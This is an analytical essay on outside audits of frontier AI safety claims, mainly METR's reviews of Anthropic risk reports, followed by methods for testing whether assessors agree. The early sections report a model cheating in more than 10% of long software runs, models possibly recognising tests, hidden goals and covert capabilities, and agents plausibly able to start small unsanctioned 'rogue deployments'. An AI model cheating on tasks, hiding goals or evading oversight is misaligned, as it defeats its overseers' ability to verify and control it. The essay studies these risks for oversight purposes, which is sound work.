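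Procedural reviews need less technical expertise, and a company that knows someone will check its records is less likely to skip a step. But reviewers still need judgement when a rule is unclear. For example, a procedural reviewer of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex release would have had to choose between the two readings of the misalignment clause before deciding whether OpenAI had missed anything.

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) covers the practical choices in a review, including who does it, what reviewers may look at, how they judge compliance and how much they publish. For each choice, it suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option. Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but also to bring security risks, costs and possible damage to the company's reputation.

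### The first review, October 2025

Anthropic wrote its first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for obligations it might take on later. The report concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, defined as actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The argument had three main claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals.

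For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small team the unredacted report, an internal review by its own staff, samples from its alignment tests and the evidence it had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below an autonomy threshold. METR also sent the company a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on. Two of these were that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability, and that it had told METR everything its researchers would consider essential.

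The checklist proved useful. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Such pressure can make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nobody could have found this from the published text, and Anthropic apparently didn't know it until METR asked.

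Other checks were less thorough. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had managed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown helped to rule out a sudden jump in ability, but METR could not verify them. Anthropic redacted the estimates from the public version, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of them.

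METR rated each claim separately for the quality of its reasoning, the adequacy of the information and whether METR agreed, so it could accept a claim while criticising the support for it. It agreed that the sabotage risk was low, but thought Anthropic had relied too much on the absence of suspicious reasoning in its tests. The second claim covered only complex tasks, but a model might not need complex reasoning to avoid mentioning a bad motive or to recognise that it was being tested. METR still considered serious misalignment unlikely because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities.

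An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists 3 and 9. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems by then. The fixes improved the risk report, but readers of the final documents can't see many of METR's original objections.

### Two versions of the March 2026 review

METR dealt with this in its next review by publishing two versions. The original *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers the report on Claude Opus 4.6 as METR received it on 11 February 2026, and the updated version covers the text that Anthropic had revised by 3 March. METR recommends reading the original version.

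The table compares the two. The issue counts come from adding up the items that METR lists in each version.

| | Report of 11 February | Report of 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Significant issues | 8 | 6 |
| Minor issues | 15 | 9 |
| Issues that METR dropped after private answers | 3 | 2 |
| Claim 1: Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Mostly agree | Agree |
| Claim 3: the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from Anthropic's tests | Uncertain | Uncertain |
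| Conclusion: the risk is very low but not negligible | Agree | Agree |

METR rated 15 claims, and only claim 1's ratings changed. Two significant issues disappeared. One was METR's objection that Anthropic considered only reinforcement learning as a likely source of misalignment, when earlier stages of training could cause it too. The other was that the report did not clearly say which abilities a model would need for sabotage.

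Two of the minor issues METR removed concerned sentences whose reasoning Anthropic had not spelled out. A company can resolve such an issue by adding the reasoning or by deleting the sentence. METR's appendix lists the issues it removed but describes what Anthropic changed in only one case, so a reader would have to compare the two risk reports to find the other changes. A drop in the number of issues is therefore only weak evidence that the argument got stronger.

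Rewriting could not fix most of the remaining issues. METR suspected that the model could tell when it was being tested, which would make good behaviour in tests less reassuring. METR wanted Anthropic to investigate how often this happened and what difference it made. METR also had its own evidence of misbehaviour. In one set of its long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably more than twice as often as its predecessor, though METR says the comparison was not rigorous.

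The staff survey also stayed in the report. Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 participants believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had originally answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question at first, but METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

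Anthropic privately told METR that an experiment on the model's ability to complete hidden side tasks had methodological problems and probably overstated that ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR's agreement with the overall conclusion depended partly on evidence from outside the report. METR would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic could not have had it when it decided to release the model, and a reviewer judging a model before release won't have such evidence either.

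### Agreeing with a conclusion but not its evidence

By May, METR had reviewed one section of Anthropic's general risk report of February 2026. That section argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

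A staff survey was again the main problem. METR thought the survey was too small and poorly framed, with questions that were too coarse, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument covered only full automation, even though AI could speed up AI research substantially, and so add to the risk, well before it could do all the work.

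METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because its own evaluations suggested that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating such a field. Another assessor with the same documents but no test results of its own might well have rejected the conclusion. METR published two versions of this review as well. In the updated one, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

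Anthropic's next risk report came out in August 2026 and is 186 pages long. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. Others are that severe misalignment of a kind Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in various cases.

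In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

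These positions are consistent because METR based its agreement mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. In a simplified calculation, the chance of a catastrophe is the chance that a model has seriously harmful goals multiplied by the chance that such a model could cause one despite the safeguards. To use invented figures, suppose the evidence about goals is so poor that the first chance could be anywhere from 1% to 30%.

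| Chance that a model with harmful goals could cause a catastrophe | Risk if the chance of harmful goals is 1% | Risk if it is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (limited model) | 0.001% | 0.03% |
| 20% (much more capable model) | 0.2% | 6% |

The limited model poses little risk even on the pessimistic assumption, so a reviewer can agree with the conclusion without believing what the company says about goals. The conclusion about the more capable model depends almost entirely on the evidence that METR found inadequate. A regulator should therefore not treat METR's agreement in October as a reason to expect the same verdict on the next model.

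### When the assessor sets the questions

In each of these reviews, METR responded to an argument Anthropic had written. METR's pilot with four companies reversed these roles. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving.

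METR chose to investigate whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would hold up well against serious efforts to stop it. It expected this to change substantially within months.

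The pilot assessed companies during a fixed period, from 16 February to 16 March, instead of assessing each model at its release. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before the public hears of it, or never release it, so a review tied to public releases would come too late or miss the model entirely.

METR is unusually frank about what it gave up to get this access. Any company could withdraw without explanation until it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether any company besides the four named took part and then withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. It removed some interesting supporting detail without telling readers.

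METR adds that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected smaller decisions too. It tried not to invite striking comparisons between them, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. Most editors would cut an indefensible claim, but the report doesn't tell readers which of the four companies monitors its agents worst.

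The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes to improve accuracy or add information. METR considers this arrangement a meaningful improvement on earlier ones.

### From reading documents to working in the office

The terms of METR's work with Anthropic have varied a lot, even within 2026.

| Published | What METR saw | Company's control over publication |
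|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, other internal documents, answers to questions, one interview | Anthropic checked the text for confidential information and changed nothing |
| March 2026 | Unredacted report, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Anthropic could veto the review, and METR reworded one minor issue |
| May 2026, four companies | Internal models and non-public information | No approval of the report, but companies could redact their information or leave the pilot |
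| October 2026 | Internal version of the risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither |
| November 2026 | Private version of the risk report and extensive non-public data | Anthropic could redact non-public information |

The October review was therefore less substantial than the one a year earlier. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight and explain that METR agreed to it before Anthropic announced better access.

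In September 2026, before that announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on every frontier AI company to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this unilaterally and compared the idea to regulators sometimes placing supervisors inside banks.

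A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that METR's team had started. Anthropic aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

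*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels for rating arrangements like these. The lowest is an audit of a system over a limited period. The highest is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Giving six people employee-like access clearly goes beyond a document review, but a company can deceive its employees too, so such access alone would not reach the top level.

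Deeper access soon produced a new kind of disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low as of 15 July. But METR thinks the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A reviewer who checked only procedure and took the company's word that a model was below the threshold could find every required step complete without learning that other steps might have been due.

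The public could see much less of the evidence this time. METR's accompanying assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That reason is respectable, since a race to automate AI research is part of what worries safety researchers, but it also suits Anthropic commercially.

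METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. A conclusion drawn from such evidence is much less informative on its own, because another competent assessor might have interpreted the evidence differently.

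### Whether closeness weakens independence

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers "No" and rejects the comparison with bank supervisors because their authority comes from the law, whereas Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the company socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors.

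Anthropic's criteria for independence mostly concern money and control. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A friendship or past relationship with the people under review would not break those rules, though accountants would usually treat a close one as a conflict of interest.

METR's published reviews give mixed evidence on whether it is too accommodating to Anthropic. It has publicly called the company's arguments inadequate more than once, including in October, when Anthropic could have vetoed the review. That makes it unlikely that METR is merely obliging. However, METR has agreed with the company's overall conclusion about risk in every one of these reviews. This may be because the conclusions were right, but a slightly too trusting assessor would have produced the same record. Nobody can distinguish the two cases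 until an assessor faces a model whose risk really is high.

Gyges's strongest argument is probably about authority. Even a perfectly independent METR could only publish its disagreement. None of its reviews could have stopped Anthropic from using a model, and a company that disliked the reviews could end the arrangement. METR could then embarrass the company by saying so publicly, but it would lose the access it needs to show that anything was wrong.

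Publishing more evidence would help outsiders judge the assessors as well as the companies. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues this in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra wants readers to be able to form their own view from an assessor's report, trusting only that the assessor isn't lying. Competent assessors would then be easier to recognise, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. The redactions that Anthropic required six weeks later show how difficult such transparency will be on the most sensitive questions.

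### Who has to hire an auditor, and what the auditor should apply

Most of these reviews have depended on the company agreeing to them. Amodei's commitment is a promise by one company, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they involve outside evaluators but doesn't require them to hire any. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) goes further by committing developers that sign its safety chapter to have independent outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risk. There are exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying duties in the EU's AI Act are mandatory.

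The most urgent deadline comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

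Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have hired their auditors. An auditor who signs a contract in December may therefore have to agree on the scope of the work before knowing what the standards require. A sensible contract would let the auditor widen the scope in February. It is also unclear how much the standards will help with substantive questions. An auditor could use them to check that a company has a process for approving a new model, but they might not cover whether the company has good enough evidence that the model is safe.

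Anthropic describes the pledge as a commitment to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", which could be very different organisations. Anthropic already works with METR, with SecureBio on biological risk and with Accenture, a consulting firm. An accounting or consulting firm would probably be more familiar with procedural reviews, while METR has spent a year on substantive ones. Companies could therefore meet the deadline with either a review that checks their paperwork or one that challenges their conclusions.

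Cotra thinks people are talking about audits before the science can support them. In her view, companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove cleanly, and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence about what the models do and how well safeguards work, which could later support shared technical standards. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' report that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

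## Testing whether strangers reach the same result

Once AI companies hire outside auditors, different audit firms will probably apply the same standards to different companies. If two firms read a standard differently, a company could pass with one and fail with the other. A regulator could check for this in advance by giving several teams the same text and the same system and comparing what they do. This is a transfer trial, because it tests whether the authors' meaning transfers to people who have only the document.

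When authors apply their own method, they can't test whether strangers would reach the same result. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for outside assessors that includes interview questions and a rubric for grading systems. The research team applied it to a document-tagging tool at a private company and a housing-allocation tool at a public agency, then interviewed six experts about it. This is reasonable early evidence that the framework can find problems, but the team already knew the purpose of every question.

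### How to run a transfer trial

1. The organisers choose one system and put together a fixed set of evidence about it. They plant a few faults in the evidence, so that they know some of the right answers.
2. They recruit two or more teams of the kind that will eventually use the text, such as audit firms. The teams may not contact the authors or each other.
3. Each team applies the text and keeps a log. Whenever a sentence could mean more than one thing, the team records the readings it considered, the one it chose and why.
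4. The organisers compare the teams' results at each step, then ask the authors which readings they intended.

The organisers have to compare the teams' results step by step because early differences affect later steps. If one AMLAS team requires a detection rate of 90% and another requires 97%, they may disagree about whether the model passes even if they understand the verification instructions the same way. The organisers can avoid this by giving every team the same threshold before verification starts. That makes the trial less realistic, but it shows which stage caused a disagreement.

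The authors can use the logs to work out what to fix. If teams read a sentence differently, the authors should rewrite it. If teams read it the same way but disagree about whether the evidence is good enough, an example of sufficient evidence might help more. The logs can also show that teams reached the same verdict for incompatible reasons and would probably disagree about the next system.

With only two teams, it is hard to tell whether an odd reading was caused by unclear text or by a team's mistake. With six, a five-to-one split suggests that one team made a mistake, while an even split suggests that the text is unclear.

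A trial of AMLAS could cover a single stage or start from a finished safety case. A trial of a frontier safety framework could take much less work, because the evidence could be a few pages about an invented model. A trial using an invented model that was High in cybersecurity but lacked long-range autonomy would probably have exposed the ambiguity behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

### Cohen's kappa

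The simplest way to compare two assessors is to count how often they agree. But some agreement happens by chance. Two people who each marked 90% of criteria as "met" at random would agree on about 82% of them. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Here is an invented example with 40 criteria.

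| | B marks "met" | B marks "not met" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks "met" | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| A marks "not met" | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 22 | 18 | 40 |

The assessors agree on 28 criteria, so observed agreement is 28/40 = 0.70. Chance agreement is what we would expect if each assessor kept the same totals but assigned the marks at random. Both would mark a criterion "met" with probability 26/40 × 22/40 = 0.3575, and both would mark it "not met" with probability 14/40 × 18/40 = 0.1575, so chance agreement is 0.515. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.515) ÷ (1 − 0.515) = 0.38, much lower than the observed agreement of 0.70.

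The organisers should also look at the direction of the disagreements. Assessor A was more lenient on eight criteria and B on four. If A had been more lenient on all 12, the two would probably have been applying different standards. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports a clear case in which experts rated AI responses about mental health on a five-point scale. Of 170 responses that rater A scored 4 for how well they kept boundaries, rater C scored 163 as 2. Averaging their scores would hide the problem. Whoever wrote the scale would have to choose a standard and describe it.

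The closest thing to a transfer trial of an AI assessment method seems to be a small test by Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*. In their framework, an assessor inspects specified files, such as build logs and vulnerability scans, and scores each security control from 0 to 3. Software then uses the scores to calculate how feasible various attacks are. Huang and colleagues formally verified this calculation, proving among other things that strengthening a control never makes an attack look more feasible.

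Two assessors gave exactly the same score in 60% of 30 cases and came within one level of each other in 96.7%. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on the weights. The assessors disagreed where the only evidence was a narrative description, which suggests that authors should ask for logs and files where they can. Automating the later steps would not remove these disagreements, because even a perfect calculation can produce different answers when two people enter different scores.

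### Why agreement isn't accuracy

If a criterion has a right answer, at least one of two assessors who disagree about it must be wrong. In the invented example, the 12 disagreements mean at least 12 errors between the two assessors, or six each on average, so their average accuracy can't be higher than 34 out of 40, or 85%. Assessors can also both be wrong when they agree. If these two were wrong about everything they agreed on, their average accuracy could be as low as 15%.

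Assessors who think alike are especially likely to share mistakes. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which AI models judged other models' responses. A Claude Opus model's agreement with itself was 0.96 when it judged the same responses repeatedly, while agreement among all three judge models, on a related measure, was only 0.64. The paper notes that neither figure estimates how often the judges were correct. Several copies of one model would be a poor substitute for several teams of strangers in a transfer trial, even if using them saved a regulator money.

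The authors' answers at the end of a trial show whether the teams understood the text as intended. To check whether the text leads to correct conclusions about safety, the organisers also need the planted faults, or evidence of what happened when people used the system.

### New York's hiring-algorithm law

Some of the best real-world evidence comes from hiring. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law prohibits employers from using certain automated tools to choose candidates unless an independent auditor has audited the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results.

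DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller's office then reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

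Percentage agreement could hide this difference. Suppose each review covered ten requirements per company, or 320 judgements in all, and the city's one problem was among the Comptroller's 17. The reviews would agree on 304 judgements, or 95%, because both would have found no problem in almost every case, but kappa would be only 0.11.

Still, the Comptroller's audit was not a transfer trial, and unclear wording may not be the main cause of the gap. According to the Comptroller, DCWP decided on potential violations without using its formal Enforcement Workbook or consulting the technical experts available to it in another city office. The 17 problems are also only potential violations. DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and declined to commit to fully investigating all 17.

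Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One team filled such gaps with its own criteria, which *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes as based partly on the law and partly on the team's experience of testing algorithms. A team with different experience would probably have written different criteria.

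Auditors differed even on the law's central calculation, the impact ratio. This is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group, so it can't be higher than 1. Yet Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found ratios above 1 in 54% of 116 audits, mostly because auditors had interpreted the comparison group differently.

One possible cause is a rule that lets auditors leave out the ratios of groups that make up less than 2% of the data. One auditor seems to have excluded such groups as the comparison group but still reported a ratio for one of them. An invented example shows how much this can matter.

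| Group | Applicants | Selected | Ratio if C can be the comparison group | Ratio if C can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 300 (50%) | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| B | 390 | 156 (40%) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| C | 10 | 8 (80%) | 1.00 | 1.60 |

US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Groups A and B are both below that level on the first reading, but no group is below it on the second.

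Most of the affected audits came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group, which aggregated its data in a way that sometimes changed the comparison group. (DCI also published Timko and Schmidt's article.) The 54% therefore does not mean that half of all auditors misread the definition. Because one firm's interpretation can affect a large share of the published results, a trial should count teams rather than documents.

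Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide whether Local Law 144 applies to their tools. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the other 373 may have broken the law, but others may have used no such tool or decided that theirs was outside its scope. A transfer trial should therefore include a borderline system and ask the teams whether the rules apply to it. Under Local Law 144, for example, a tool counts if the employer gives its output more weight than any other criterion. Teams could consider a manager who looks at the tool's score first but claims to give the interview more weight.

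### When rating bodies disagree

Several organisations rate AI developers on safety, and comparing their results can seem to test whether strangers agree. Stelling and colleagues compare the three sets of ratings below, including their own for SaferAI.

| Rating | What it covers | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Published safety frameworks only, on 65 criteria | 20% | 21% |
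| AI Lab Watch | Safety practices more broadly | 20% | 5% |
| Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index | 33 indicators in six areas | Higher than Meta | Lower than Google DeepMind |

The ratings differ mostly because they use different criteria. The two organisations' matching scores of 20% for Google DeepMind are a coincidence. SaferAI used to count all public documents, so its older scores aren't directly comparable with these either.

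Two organisations would have to apply a criterion to the same passage to find out whether they read it differently. One of SaferAI's criteria is that a framework should define, at least qualitatively, the maximum risk the company will accept. Suppose a company writes in its framework that it wants to prevent incidents that kill thousands of people. One scorer might accept this as a limit. Another might object that it describes a harm but not how likely a harm the company will accept. Both scorers could be competent, and their overall ratings would not reveal the disagreement.

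Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree, particularly over whether a framework addresses a criterion "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%). Their reviewers kept revising the scores until few disagreements remained. This probably improved the scores, but it means the final agreement doesn't show how often strangers would agree.

Testing whether strangers reach the same result would take fairly little work, because SaferAI has published its criteria and its reasons for all 780 scores. A new team could re-score a sample of them without seeing the originals, then calculate a weighted kappa to measure how closely the two sets agree. The result would matter for close rankings. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, moving three of them from 25% to 50% would add about 1.2 percentage points to a company's score, which could be enough to put Google DeepMind ahead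 of Meta.

### Drafting choices that a trial can test

The authors can test a new wording by giving it to half the teams and the old wording to the other half, with the same evidence. If the new wording is better, the teams using it should agree more often and read it as the authors intended. Each invented example below includes a case on which teams using the old wording might disagree.

| Unclear wording | Clearer wording | Case to give the teams |
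|---|---|---|
| The model shall detect pedestrians with 93% accuracy | The model shall detect at least 93% of the pedestrians within 80 metres | Most of the test images contain nobody |
| Models with strong hacking abilities, in conjunction with autonomy, need extra safeguards | A model needs extra safeguards if it has strong hacking abilities and can act autonomously. One without the other is not enough | A model has strong hacking abilities but little autonomy |
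| The company will confirm that the risk is acceptable | The head of safety will decide in writing whether the risk is acceptable, and only the board can overrule that decision | The safety team rejects a model and the product team approves it |

The first change defines the denominator, which would have prevented the confusion over SMIRK's detection rate. The second makes the "and" explicit. Authors who wanted the safeguards to apply in both cases could write "whether or not it can act autonomously" instead.

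The third change is to name a decision-maker. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks often don't specify who makes the final decision or who has a veto over actions such as pausing development. The median developer scored 0% for having a dedicated executive risk officer. Naming the person lets two outsiders agree on whether the company followed its own procedure, though it doesn't make that person's decision right.

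Worked examples help with cases that a definition doesn't anticipate. In most of the hiring tools that Gerchick and colleagues studied, being selected was good for the applicant. But two of the tools looked for signs such as plagiarism, so being "selected" was bad and a high selection rate had the opposite of its usual meaning. Including one such example in the rules could prevent a serious mistake.

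The examples should include failures as well as successes. One auditor in the same study gave tools a "pass" on various standards, even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool in any respect. Without an example of a failure, a new assessor might not know what counts as one.

The authors should also publish a record of how they have interpreted the text. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page links to a set of frequently asked questions alongside the law and the rule. The logs from a transfer trial would show which questions a similar page should cover. Each answer should be dated so that a company can't defend an earlier decision with an interpretation published later.

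### The box-ticking objection

When precise rules let a company know exactly what an assessor will measure, the company can improve the measurement without making its system safer. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits of AI developers could turn into "a checkbox exercise". They add that AI systems change constantly, so an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Detailed rules written for this year's models may lead assessors to examine the wrong things in next year's.

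Local Law 144 shows how this can happen. For tools that score applicants, auditors must compare the share of each group that scores above the median. The rule is fairly precise, but as Gerchick and colleagues point out, employers set their own cut-offs. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. Every auditor could calculate the same impact ratio of 1, which looks fair. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and 80 of them are men, a woman is a quarter as likely as a man to get an interview, and the audits would miss this.

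Authors can make rules clearer without turning every judgement into a formula, though. They can define what to count, who decides and what to record, and leave the choice of tests to the assessor. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that audits follow a standardised process, but that auditors choose their methods, change the scope when new issues emerge and set their own metrics instead of accepting the company's. Vague rules allow box-ticking too, because a company that has promised "appropriate safeguards" can claim to have kept its promise by writing a document with that title.

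Authors can also partly solve the problem of rapid change by planning for their rules to go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings should state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Authors could likewise give each threshold in their detailed rules an expiry date, or list the events that should trigger a review. They could repeat the trial whenever they revised the rules, since a trial with an invented model needs only a few pages of evidence.

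The objection still partly holds for questions that nobody knows how to answer yet, such as whether a model would hide dangerous goals. Competent assessors should sometimes disagree about these. If a regulator required a high kappa, assessors might start copying each other, or the authors might replace a hard question with an easy one. For such questions, a transfer trial should check only that the teams understood the question the same way, and the framework should require assessors to publish their reasons and how confident they are.
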